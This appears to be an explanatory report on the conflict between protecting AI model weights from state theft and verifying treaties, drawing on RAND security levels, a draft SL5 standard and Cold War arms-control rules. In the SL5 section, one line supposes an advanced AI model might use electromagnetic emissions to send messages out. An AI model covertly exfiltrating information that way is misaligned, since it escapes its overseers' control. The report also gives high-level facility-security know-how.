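# Protecting AI model weights from theft under treaties that forbid concealment

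## The conflict between guarding AI models and proving compliance

Protecting an AI model from theft means keeping information from foreign states, but proving that a country obeys a limit on AI means giving them much of the same information. Suppose a company trains its most capable model in a data centre, a building full of specialised computer chips, and a rival state sends an inspector under a treaty that limits AI training. The inspector would need the building's address to count the chips, a staff list to arrange interviews, and a log of the chips' work to check whether a forbidden training run took place. A spy for the same state could use this information to plan a break-in, find people to bribe and learn a good deal about how the company builds its models.

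AI companies mostly hear from people who worry about spies. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of protection for AI models. Measures at the highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), should plausibly stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. No treaty yet subjects AI companies to inspection, but a draft AI treaty would ban concealment, and nuclear arms control has half a century of experience with such bans.

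### What the spy wants and what the inspector has to check

A spy's main target is the model's weights, because whoever copies them has the model. The weights are a very long list of numbers that make up most of a current AI model and determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. During training, computers run huge amounts of data through the model and adjust the weights a little at a time to improve its outputs.

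*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that training the largest models takes tens of thousands of leading chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. It also estimates that once a developer has published a large model's weights, other people can make small changes to the model and run it on a modest scale for thousands of dollars. The second estimate is for models that companies release on purpose, but a thief with the weights of a secret model would be in much the same position. The biggest models, however, need far more than a home computer to run.

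A company can change a stolen password, but it can't disable or take back a stolen copy of model weights. The company still has the original and may not notice the theft. Even if the thief is caught and returns a file, other copies may remain, and Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to show credibly that nobody has copied a set of data.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) name two violations that a verifier (the state or body that checks compliance) would have to detect. The first is a training run that breaks the rules, for instance by using more computation than the treaty allows. Training the most powerful models of 2024 took roughly 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The second violation is a data centre that the treaty does not permit. The verifier may not know that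 such a data centre exists, but a forbidden run can also happen inside a building the verifier knows well, so the verifier needs some record of what the chips did there. Because a company can spread one training run over several sites, as Harack and colleagues point out, a verifier who finds only small jobs at each site still has to work out whether they belong to a single model.

A country can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but it cannot prove in the same way that it has no secret data centre. Verifiers partly get around this by starting from a declaration, which is a formal list of sites, equipment or activities, and looking for what it omits. They can also count chips. If they know how many advanced chips a country owns and can account for nearly all of them, the remainder limits the size of anything hidden, provided that nobody is making chips in secret. Both methods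 lead verifiers to seek the same inventories and addresses that a security officer would want to keep secret.

Five of the ten verification methods that Wasil and colleagues describe need no permission from the state being inspected: satellite and heat imaging, tips from insiders, electricity monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. The paper gives a way to defeat each one. A builder could put the data centre underground and pump its heat into a large body of water. The paper lists "secrecy measures" and keeping the organisation small as ways to stop insiders from talking. A company that fears spies would do the same, since a small and discreet staff gives spies fewer people to recruit, but this also leaves fewer people who might report a breach. A verifier cannot tell from outside whether the company meant to keep out spies or hide a breach.

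### The promise of 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union included a rule about concealment in both agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), signed on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Neither provided for inspectors. Each side would check the other by national technical means (NTM), a state's own ways of watching from outside, such as satellites and signals collection.

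Article XII of the ABM Treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement contain the same three promises. Each party would use its national technical means of verification (NTM) in line with international law. Each would refrain from interfering with the other's NTM, a duty that no earlier treaty had contained, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*. The Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) reproduces the text of the third promise, the anti-concealment clause, in which each side agrees "not to use deliberate concealment measures which impede verification" of its compliance by NTM. This duty "shall not require changes in current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices." Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, traced related protections for monitoring satellites through later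 treaties, including SALT II in 1979 and START in 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union also declared where their missiles were.

The clause allowed a lot of secrecy because it banned only deliberate measures that impeded verification of a limit in the agreement. A shipyard that had always worked under a roof could keep the roof, though the American delegation stated for the record six days before the signing that it considered Article V important for the fitting out and berthing of submarines.

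The dispute over what counted as "deliberate" concealment began with weather shelters. The US State Department describes it in *Compliance With SALT I Agreements* (July 1979), available on GovInfo as part of a Senate hearing. This is the American account, issued a month after the signing of SALT II, when the administration wanted the Senate's consent. Since 1962, American crews had put small shelters over Minuteman missile silos while working on them. In 1973 they switched to prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet, roughly four times the size of the largest earlier model. Between four and twelve were in use at any time, each staying over a silo for ten days to four weeks. The Soviet side called this deliberate concealment. The Americans replied that the shelters' only purpose was to keep out the weather.

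If "deliberate" refers to motive, the Americans had the stronger argument. That did not help them much, because the shelters blocked Soviet satellites' view regardless of why they were used. In 1977 the United States cut the shelters' size by almost half, but the Soviets said they still impeded verification. In May 1979 the United States stopped using them. The two governments then agreed to a common understanding, attached to SALT II, that prohibits silo shelters that impede verification by NTM and does not mention motive.

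The word "impede" left unclear how much concealment was forbidden. Soviet concealment around strategic weapons programmes grew substantially during 1974. The United States judged that none of it prevented verification, but complained because it could impede verification later if it kept spreading. By early 1975 American analysts had concluded that the spread had stopped. In 1977 they saw a large net over a test silo that the Soviets were converting. The United States made a more specific complaint this time. The parties had agreed that the dimensions of modernised silos would grow by no more than 10 to 15 percent, and the net hid what a satellite would have to measure. The Soviet Union maintained that the agreement did not apply to this activity, and later removed the net.

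The two governments could argue about such issues in the Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private at least twice a year. SALT II expressly added "unintended impeding of verification" to the commission's business, so that a party could ask for a remedy without accusing the other of bad faith.

An AI company with good security would be in a weaker position under this clause than the crews with their shelters. The crews could say that concealment was a side effect, but a company that hides a site from foreign intelligence services is concealing it on purpose, and those services may well work for the government trying to verify the treaty. The company could defend itself only by showing that the concealment does not "impede" verification, either because the hidden thing has no bearing on any treaty limit or because the verifier can check the limit another way. The exception for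 current practices would also protect an ordinary roof, which is enough to hide what chips compute. A rule that protects the view from a satellite would therefore leave most of the checking undone, and someone would have to go inside or receive records from there.

### Access that reassures also exposes

Letting inspectors in creates its own security risk. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that this risk is one reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. A state will accept a limit only if it has enough access to tell whether its rival is complying. The same access shows it where the rival is vulnerable, which would be useful in a later crisis or war, so beyond some level of access the rival would rather have no agreement. A deal is possible only if the access one state needs is no greater than the access the other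 will allow. Otherwise, two honest governments will fail to agree on a limit even if both would prefer one to an arms race.

A 2026 article in War on the Rocks that applies this argument to AI opens with the 1963 talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismology could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each one was also an opportunity for espionage. That year's treaty did not cover underground tests. The two sides also disagreed about other things, including how inspections would work, so the episode illustrates the conflict between verification and secrecy but does not prove that it decided the outcome.

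The tradeoff does not fully explain why arms control fails. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, and Harack and colleagues say one of the main reasons is that inspectors would have had to collect trade secrets from the biotechnology industry. But the same report notes that great powers thought covert violations unlikely to threaten their security seriously, which gave them little reason to pursue verification of any kind. AI may be different. If governments come to regard a secret lead in AI as decisive, they will want much more certainty about each other, which raises *a*.

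According to Harack and colleagues, the severity of the tradeoff depends on three things. The first is how sensitive the information is. An enemy would have only modest interest in the addresses of chips that a bank uses to detect fraud, but could use the addresses of chips that an army depends on to choose targets.

The tradeoff also depends on how much unrelated information a verification method reveals. A method that showed only compliance might involve no tradeoff. This is difficult for AI because one cluster of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To check whether a declared run stayed under a threshold, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, the wiring between chips, their rate of use, network traffic and details of the training job. According to the War on the Rocks article, the monitor could learn from these how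 fast a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities do national-security work. Even a narrow series of reports may reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments once an analyst compares it with satellite pictures and hiring records. A rival can also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI.

The third is how much the rival can already see without an inspection. If its intelligence services know everything that an inspection would reveal by accident, the inspection gives nothing more away. Sometimes outside observation is enough to verify an agreement. The naval agreements of the early twentieth century needed no inspectors because governments thought it impossible to hide the building of a fleet. Data centres and their power supplies are similarly visible, but the computation inside them is not, and Harack and colleagues conclude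 that unilateral monitoring alone cannot reliably verify rules on AI. The more successfully companies follow the advice to hide, the less a rival knows beforehand and the more any later inspection would expose.

Sources disagree about how far technology can reduce this conflict. Harack and colleagues think that a few years of serious work could make rules on data-centre computation verifiable while protecting all parties' secrets. The War on the Rocks article supports the same goal but describes achieving it against a determined state as a conjecture. Nobody has run such a system between rivals, so the article's judgement fits the present evidence better.

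### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

As of late November 2026, no AI treaty with inspections exists. The nearest thing to a negotiation between the two leading AI powers is a dialogue that the United States and China agreed to start when Donald Trump received Xi Jinping at a summit in September. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("SI" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI) and said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments also agreed on a direct line for AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews's *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). China publicly welcomed the dialogue, as The Express Tribune reported in *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

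In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the dialogue now existed. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he gave much the same list, and warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, before leaving for a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. In Shenzhen Trump also declared that he opposed "any form of globalist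 regulation" of the technology.

Nothing on Bessent's list requires a state to declare a site or admit an inspector. With an incident line, each government decides what to report, so the conflict with security hardly arises. It would arise under the agreement that the War on the Rocks article uses as its test case, which would require states to declare every training run above a set size in advance and let a joint secretariat check the records. According to the article, a country might refuse if it believes that it is ahead and that a lead in AI will last, because it would gain little from warning its rival.

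In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), an essay with James McKeon on what nuclear verification can teach AI researchers, Ankit Panda argues that the main obstacles to robust nuclear verification are political, both domestic and international, and expects the same for AI. Technical work would add further delay. Harack and colleagues estimate that serious work on installing a verification system must start at least a year, and perhaps a few years, before anyone can use it at full scale.

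## What the highest security level asks AI companies to hide

Good security, like verification, takes years to install. A company that wants to keep the most capable states away from its models has to design the building, order suitable chips and vet its staff long before it needs the protection. Companies may well do this before any AI treaty exists. Inspectors would then arrive at sites whose walls, doors and rules were designed for security without inspections in mind.

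### Five levels, five kinds of attacker

RAND (2024) set out the security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, after interviews with about thirty specialists from AI companies, government and the security industry. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker. For each level, RAND lists the measures it considers the minimum for stopping that class. A company at any level should also have the measures listed for all lower levels.

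| Level | Whom it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Login with more than one proof of identity; a record of who used sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; guards at data centres; a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
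| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, which the top states can run more than 100 times a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; a ban on unauthorised devices; vetting of investors; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection; supervision of everyone who enters; eight independent layers |

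RAND offers these lists to help companies judge their defences, not as a standard to certify against. The specialists mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the strongest states. Some also insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or impossible.

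In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5. Off-the-shelf products could not defend a system connected to the internet against a determined, capable state. So SL5 puts the weights on a completely isolated network, except for copies that serve customers, and calls for protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence.

### A building that nobody can see or hear into

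*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., March 2026) is a draft specification for the top level, SL5. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of choosing to. It is planning for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars.

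The draft contains 43 controls in ten families, such as physical protection, personnel security and supply-chain risk. Thiergart and colleagues took the controls from existing US government catalogues, mainly one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and added instructions for AI companies. They included only measures that companies must plan years ahead, and later versions will add many more.

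Any system with network access to the protected models must be in a "Red Zone", built to American rules for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous, soundproofed shell. The zone may have windows only where a safety code requires them, and these must not open and must be shielded against light and radio signals. Each entrance is a small chamber between two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind an authorised person. These controls hide the layout of the machines, the screens and the staff's conversations from anyone outside.

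Computers also leak information through the faint radio signals their circuits give off and the patterns in which they draw electricity, both of which can reflect what a machine is doing. The draft requires radio shielding around the whole zone and a separately conditioned power supply. Cabinets that hold the most sensitive systems need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, over a wide range of frequencies. Thiergart and colleagues say such heavy shielding is needed because foreign states can extract information from the emissions, and because an advanced AI model might one day use them to send messages out.

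The highest security level hides only the clues about what the chips are computing. The building remains visible, and the fences and controlled areas that the draft suggests around the Red Zone would make it easier to recognise.

### Where the weights are and who supplies the chips

The company keeps the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of the network that contain as little software as possible. Each enclave must fit inside a single facility, and a company may run several but may not connect them. A physical limit on outgoing traffic makes copying a whole model out too slow to be practical. The company moves anything too large for that limit on encrypted disks.

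The draft SL5 standard may make it infeasible to spread one training run over several sites. A verifier might welcome that, because Harack and colleagues had warned that a company could make a run harder to recognise by spreading it out. Thiergart and colleagues list the problem of multi-site training among their main open questions, and speculate that staff could carry updates between sites on disks once a day. If nobody finds a good workaround, a company at SL5 would have to do its largest runs in one building.

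The chip controls protect the weights and other data from anyone who breaks into the surrounding computers or taps the cables. Chips in an enclave encrypt the data they send one another and run only code that carries an approved signature. Each chip has an identity key from the manufacturer, which it can use to prove to a remote party which chip it is and what software it started with. Companies would check this proof before sending sensitive data to a chip, but it would also help a verifier check chips against a declared list.

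Other chip controls would hinder inspectors. The draft calls for chips that detect tampering and suggests they might respond by erasing sensitive data, so an inspector who opened a chip to examine it could destroy the evidence.

Nine of the controls concern the supply chain. The company must keep an inventory of its suppliers, with the products each one provides and how critical they are, and must pass its security requirements down to subcontractors. It must also examine critical parts for tampering, for instance by X-ray. These controls are meant to keep out compromised parts, and the draft contains no instruction to hide the inventory. But a spy could use the inventory to choose a supplier to infiltrate, and an inspector could use it to find out whether the company had bought more chips than it declared.

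### Vetting the staff

The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels. The lowest covers ordinary corporate access, and the highest covers the few custodians of the weights. Applicants fill in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances. For the top two levels, the company also interviews the applicants and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

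People with more access have more obligations. People at the third level must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and people at the fourth must give notice of travel. Custodians accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company. Two people, including a custodian, must approve important operations on the weights.

All this gives the company a detailed file on the background, foreign contacts and travel of each employee in a sensitive role. A foreign intelligence service would find these files extremely useful. A verifier needs them much less, since an inspector who wants to interview the engineers on a training run needs their names and roles but not details of their private lives.

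### Secrets that people carry in their heads

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. These are much harder to protect than weights, which make up a large file in a known place. They are valuable because they reduce the need for chips. For language models between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, an almost threefold saving each year. A thief can use a stolen model at once, but he can apply the method behind it to every model he trains afterwards, as long as he has the chips, data and engineers to do so.

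Defences for model weights depend heavily on the weights being large. The largest models take up terabytes, so a company can keep them on a few machines, monitor those machines and limit how fast data leaves. An insight may take only a few sentences to explain, and limits on network traffic can't stop researchers from remembering it, writing it on whiteboards or discussing it with colleagues. Even the most valuable ideas can be short. For example, the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is compact enough that someone could reveal it in an overheard phone call.

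RAND consulted twenty specialists for its report, and they consistently ranked human intelligence as their top concern. They meant both foreign recruiters and employees who say too much at conferences or among friends, and technical controls do little to stop either.

The report's central remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the know-how so that one theft or one disloyal employee cannot expose all of it. RAND illustrates the problem with an imaginary company whose training team has found a way to use far less computation. When a researcher on another team asks about it, a colleague pastes the full method into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and the researcher downloads it to her laptop. She had a good reason to ask, but she probably needed only part of the answer.

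Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five security levels, with stricter separation of sensitive research at each level from the second up. At the second, managers share this research only with the teams that need it. At the third, the company sets up formal compartments with codenames, lists of authorised people and separate non-disclosure agreements. At the fourth, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so a thief who steals one set cannot decrypt the other compartments' data. At the fifth, people in the most sensitive compartments work in only one of them, and the company may buy equipment for different compartments from different suppliers.

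Restricting who knows the protected insights hampers research considerably, because research often advances when people combine ideas from different teams. The highest security level also rules out remote work on those insights, restricts travel, and may require staff to live on site. The specialists disagreed about whether such measures were worthwhile. Most of those from intelligence services considered shielded rooms and similar physical protection essential against states, but some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they justified the expense.

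Compartments would also limit what an inspector could learn by questioning staff. An engineer who was told about only one part of a project might not know whether her work belonged to a larger training run, and she would be less likely to notice a treaty breach and tip off a verifier. RAND recommends that companies protect staff who report security concerns, but the recommendation is meant to serve the company's own security. A treaty that relied on tips would need separate protection for people who spoke to the verifier.

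### Addresses and names

None of the 43 controls in the draft standard requires a company to keep a data centre's address secret or its staff anonymous. Thiergart and colleagues write openly about networks that connect data centres to remote offices in places such as San Francisco, and they discuss the choice of site in terms of how many barriers a company can put around it. Secrecy requirements could still appear, because the draft is incomplete and leaves the details of staff security to a separate framework.

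Neither RAND's SL4 list nor its SL5 list includes an instruction to keep the site or the workforce secret, but a company could choose to stretch a few of the measures to cover addresses and names. SL4 includes "designating sensitive details of the weight security system", and a company might decide that the location is one of those details. SL5 adds protection for executives and for people who handle sensitive material, which might be easier if fewer outsiders knew who they were.

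The 2026 report on insights goes further in controlling what outsiders hear. It asks companies to review employees' papers, blog posts and social media profiles when they might touch on sensitive work. Compartments have codenames that reveal nothing about their contents, and the key to the codenames is secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also want companies to block the view of screens and whiteboards from outside. These measures all conceal what people are working on, so a government could declare where a data centre is and who runs it without abandoning any measure in the three documents, provided that the company had not itself classed those facts as sensitive.

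### What a foreign inspection would break

Only people with the highest clearance may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else needs a cleared escort throughout, and the company logs everything they do. Thiergart and colleagues wrote this rule for suppliers and less senior staff, but it would also allow a foreign inspector to enter.

The escort would still hinder inspectors, who learn the most when they can go where nobody planned to take them. The host decides how quickly an escort appears and which door she opens first. Under the draft, inspectors also could not enter without being logged. The log would give the company, and probably its government, an exact record of what the inspectors looked at, from which they could work out what the inspectors suspected.

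Equipment is a more serious obstacle. The draft bans cameras, microphones and every wireless device from Red Zones. RAND's lists add a ban on unauthorised devices at SL4 and rigorous inspection of devices at SL5. The 2026 report would also have guards check departing visitors for documents, drives and photographs. An inspector would normally want to bring a camera or measuring instrument and take the results home. If she uses the company's equipment instead, she has to trust a device owned by the party she is checking.

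Remote monitoring would break the draft's most basic rule, the ban on outside connections. A verifier could not install a meter that sent readings to a foreign capital over the internet, so the readings would have to stay on site or leave by an approved physical route. Monitoring software would be almost as difficult to install, because the enclaves may run only code that the company has tested and signed. The company would first have to examine and approve the verifier's program.

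The strictest restrictions protect know-how. At RAND's highest security level for insights, only people cleared by a single country may have access, with "no routine sharing" with foreign governments or foreign staff. A foreign inspector who read the training code would break this rule regardless of her escort or equipment, but one who only counted chips would not. The conflict therefore depends on how closely inspectors must examine the computation, and a limit on the number of chips would be much easier to reconcile with top security than a limit on training methods.

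Two further recommendations could damage a verifier's confidence even if the company meant no harm. At the fourth level for insights, RAND suggests planting slightly altered versions of sensitive documents, such as a training recipe with changed settings, so that a leaked copy shows who leaked it. A company that gave an inspector a decoy by mistake would have supplied false information under a treaty. At the same level, RAND also suggests that working copies of sensitive data expire after a set time. A verifier who asked for them a year later would find nothing, and could not easily tell an automatic deletion from a cover-up.

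Other measures at the highest security level would help the verifier. RAND wants companies to write important records, such as access logs, to storage that nobody can overwrite. A treaty could require companies to keep records of large training runs in the same way and to leave decoys out of them.

### Present security and the case for government facilities

There is little public evidence on how well the leading companies protect their models. In *Security*, an undated talk that the AI safety organisation FAR.AI published some time after RAND's 2024 report, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. That would not meet RAND's SL2, which allows weights only on servers. The speaker expected companies to move the weights into data centres over time.

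RAND is a little more encouraging in its 2026 report. It considers it likely that many companies have already adopted the basic measures for protecting insights, or should be interested in doing so. But those measures are only meant to stop amateurs and opportunistic professionals.

The highest security level was still out of reach in March 2026, when Thiergart and colleagues found gaps in the security of commercial AI chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, relied on a separate processor to isolate their memory, and commercial security designs did not cover physical attacks. Chip makers have to build in such features at the design stage, so companies cannot order them on demand. OpenAI's security chief and several Anthropic staff contributed to the draft, but Thiergart and colleagues say this does not imply endorsement.

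Companies also cannot easily prove how secure they are. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from IAPS, a think tank on AI policy, calls for a standard that begins with current best practice and rises in stages to protection against states. Such a standard would let companies credibly show investors, insurers and customers how secure they are. Under the SL5 draft, by contrast, a company's own security manager certifies the building. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this offers meaningful assurance compared with a government's approval.

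The main argument for involving the government is about vetting staff. A private company can check only what the law lets it see, and Thiergart and colleagues call its vetting "inherently limited" against the attackers they have in mind. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new laws. Governments and their contractors can also get higher-grade encryption equipment than ordinary companies can buy. RAND similarly concluded in both its reports that the top levels would probably, or at least possibly, need help from the national security community. Nevo, who co-wrote both RAND reports, proposes a national programme in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* to secure American AI against theft, malicious changes and sabotage.

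However, a rival who cannot see into a classified facility may assume the worst about it. The timing of a move to SL5 could also cause alarm. Thiergart and colleagues intend the level mainly for a company that is close to automating AI research, since models with that ability could rapidly accelerate further progress. If a company cut its outside connections, stopped its researchers from travelling and moved them into shielded rooms under government protection, a foreign intelligence service could reasonably conclude that the company believed it was near that point. The foreign government might then speed up its own programme or try to sabotage the American one.

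States do not always react this way. The United States complained about the Soviet concealment of 1974, but verification continued because satellites could still see enough. Satellites offer less reassurance about AI, since they cannot see what chips compute. Foreign governments depend more on published papers, conference talks, travelling researchers and people who change jobs. The measures for protecting insights would cut off most of these sources, whether a company or a government imposed them.

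The worry about suspicion is therefore well founded, but it is a stronger argument against secrecy about the work than against government control. A private company can already be as closed as a classified site. If a government ran the facility and signed a treaty, it could open the facility to outsiders without first getting a company's agreement.

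## How START had rivals declare the locations of their missiles

A government that agreed to open its AI facilities to a rival would have to decide how much to tell the rival and who else could know. The United States and the Soviet Union made those decisions about their nuclear missiles in the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed on 31 July 1991. The treaty gave each side seven years to cut its deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers to a combined 1,600, and the warheads counted on them to 6,000. In 1972 the two governments had promised only not to hide their launchers from each other's satellites. START I also required them to list their weapons, state where they kept them and let inspectors check the list.

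### What each side handed over

Under START, the United States and the Soviet Union declared their missiles in a database in a memorandum attached to the treaty. It recorded how many missiles, launchers and bombers of each type each base held, and included measurements and photographs. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, a US government commentary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, gives the opening totals for 1 September 1990. The United States declared 2,246 missiles and bombers with 10,563 warheads, and the Soviet Union declared 2,500 with 10,271. The warhead totals follow the treaty's own counting rules, so they differ from the number actually deployed.

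Each side also gave the latitude and longitude of its facilities. The U.S. State Department's *Annex J to the MOU* set the usual precision at one minute of arc, about one nautical mile. An earlier treaty on shorter-range missiles had required some coordinates to the second. According to FAS, the two sides settled on minutes because the Soviets worried that finer coordinates might have military value. If the other side could not tell two similar places apart, the owner had 15 days to explain the difference or supply better coordinates. Inspectors could therefore identify each base, but an error of up to a mile is far too large for aiming a warhead at a silo.

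The third item was a site diagram, a scale drawing of each site that inspectors might visit. It showed the boundary, the main roads, the entrances and the buildings that could hold the declared weapons or their support equipment. The owner could leave out a building if its doors were too small for a missile or launcher. On diagrams of the bases for missile trains, the owner could also leave out the buildings where it stored re-entry vehicles, the parts of a missile that carry the warheads. The two sides exchanged the first diagrams on 30 August 1991, a month after signing the treaty.

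The two governments kept their declarations up to date through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in permanent contact with each other. They sent new figures every six months and reported individual changes in between, and the receiving center had to acknowledge each message within an hour. The U.S. State Department's *Notification Protocol* required the message to include coordinates when a change involved a silo or a base.

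American and Soviet satellites had been photographing silos for years, so each side learned little from the other's declared silo coordinates. The declaration was useful mainly because it was supposed to be complete. START I required each side to keep its deployed silo launchers inside its declared missile bases, so an analyst who found one anywhere else could identify a violation without first working out how many launchers the rival had.

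### Who could read it

The rival government received the full list, but the public received only part of it. Either side could publish the 1990 database, including the other side's figures, and the United States did so. The coordinates and diagrams went into a separate agreement that the two governments kept secret. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Related Agreements* explains that the Soviet Union wanted the secrecy, since the United States did not normally classify the locations of its own facilities. The United States could continue to publish its own locations. The Senate received the text of the secret agreement and a classified analysis.

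Annex J allowed officials to see the secret material if they needed it to carry out the treaty. It barred the receiving government from releasing the material to the public, but did not require it to keep the coordinates from its own military planners.

The U.S. State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002) sets out the more detailed rules that the two sides agreed on in 1994 for publishing their routine messages. Either side could publish the contents of most messages three months after the activity they described had ended. For sensitive movements, such as a missile train leaving its base, the sender could extend the delay indefinitely. Neither side could ever publish the other's coordinates, a person's name or passport number, or a request to see particular launchers. The names in these messages were mainly those of inspectors, monitors and their aircrew.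 None of the roughly 150 kinds of message in the document listed the people who worked at a missile base.

New START, the successor treaty that Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in Prague in 2010, made less information public. Under Article VII, reproduced in NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, each side could publish its own data and the overall totals, but it needed the other's agreement to publish anything else it had learned. Coordinates and diagrams stayed secret unless both sides agreed otherwise. *Where is the New START data*, a 2011 post on a site about Russian nuclear forces, argued that nothing stopped the United States from publishing nearly all of its own data and that withholding coordinates did no harm.

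These rules kept the locations from the public and other countries but not from the rival, the most likely attacker. A similar confidentiality rule for AI would keep criminals and smaller states from reading the declaration, but the most capable thief would still receive a copy.

### Missiles that move

A missile on a truck or train is hard to destroy because it can move and an attacker does not know where it is. This also makes it hard to count. If each side had always reported where its mobile missiles were, the other could have counted them easily, but the missiles would have lost their protection.

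START I required each side to declare the areas where its road-mobile launchers operated, instead of their positions. According to the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, each launcher was based in a "restricted area" of at most five square kilometres. Up to ten launchers could share a restricted area, and its garages could not hold more launchers than the owner had declared for it. Around the restricted areas lay a "deployment area" of up to 125,000 square kilometres, slightly smaller than England. The owner declared the boundaries of both. A launcher could drive anywhere in the deployment area for training, maintenance or testing without notifying the other side, but it had to return to its restricted area.

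START let missile trains move more freely but required their owners to disclose more about them. Each side could have up to seven bases for the trains. A train on a routine trip could go anywhere in the country, but its owner had to report its departure and return, and could have no more than half of its rail launchers out on such trips at once. Trains carrying the same type of missile normally had to have the same arrangement of cars, so that they were easier to recognise.

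A rival could check the numbers by asking to see some of the launchers. The host had to open the roofs of the garages in the chosen areas and park the launchers beside them or halfway out. The display had to begin within 12 hours of the request and last until 18 hours after the request, so satellites had at least six hours to photograph the launchers. The same procedure applied to trains and heavy bombers.

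Each side could request seven such displays a year, with no more than two at the same road-mobile missile base, train parking site or air base. One request could cover at most ten percent of the other side's road-mobile launchers, all from a single base, so a government that used all seven requests on these launchers would see no more than 70 percent of them in a year. The limits also made displays less useful for preparing an attack, since at least 90 percent of the launchers stayed out of view each time.

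Besides the displays, the checks included a serial number on each mobile missile and round-the-clock monitoring of the factories that produced these missiles. After a large exercise that sent launchers away from their bases, inspectors could visit a base and check that the launchers there and those still away did not together exceed the declared number. An analyst who knew how many missiles had left the factory and how many each base claimed did not have to follow every launcher.

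START I made one large exception, which let either side begin an "operational dispersal" in a crisis and send its missiles, submarines and bombers away from their bases. The treaty did not limit how often or how long a side could do this. During a dispersal, the side could suspend inspections, displays and most of its messages. After the dispersal, messages had to resume within three days and inspections after four, and the other side could ask for two extra displays within the next month. Both governments accepted that they might lose sight of each other's forces when they were most worried about them, because neither would agree to expose its missiles during a possible war.

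### Covers and shelters at missile bases

START I kept the 1972 promise not to hide weapons from satellites but dropped the word "deliberate", which had caused years of argument about motives. Similar wording in an AI treaty would benefit a company that hides its work from foreign spies, because its security measures would be judged only by whether they impeded verification, not by its intentions.

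START I also exempted from the ban "cover or concealment practices at ICBM bases and deployment areas" and the use of environmental shelters, which protect weapons from the weather. (An ICBM is an intercontinental ballistic missile.) SALT II had prohibited silo shelters that impeded verification, but START I permitted environmental shelters without this condition. The treaty text includes no reason for the change, but it was probably that the two sides no longer relied on satellites alone. A government could send inspectors to a base if a shelter blocked the view, or ask the host to open the roof of a garage.

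New START kept the exception to the concealment ban for missile bases and environmental shelters but no longer mentioned deployment areas. Its articles also did not require either side to display weapons on request, as START had. Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) describes the system of checks as simpler and cheaper than the first treaty's, though it still included a database of locations, messages about changes, and inspections.

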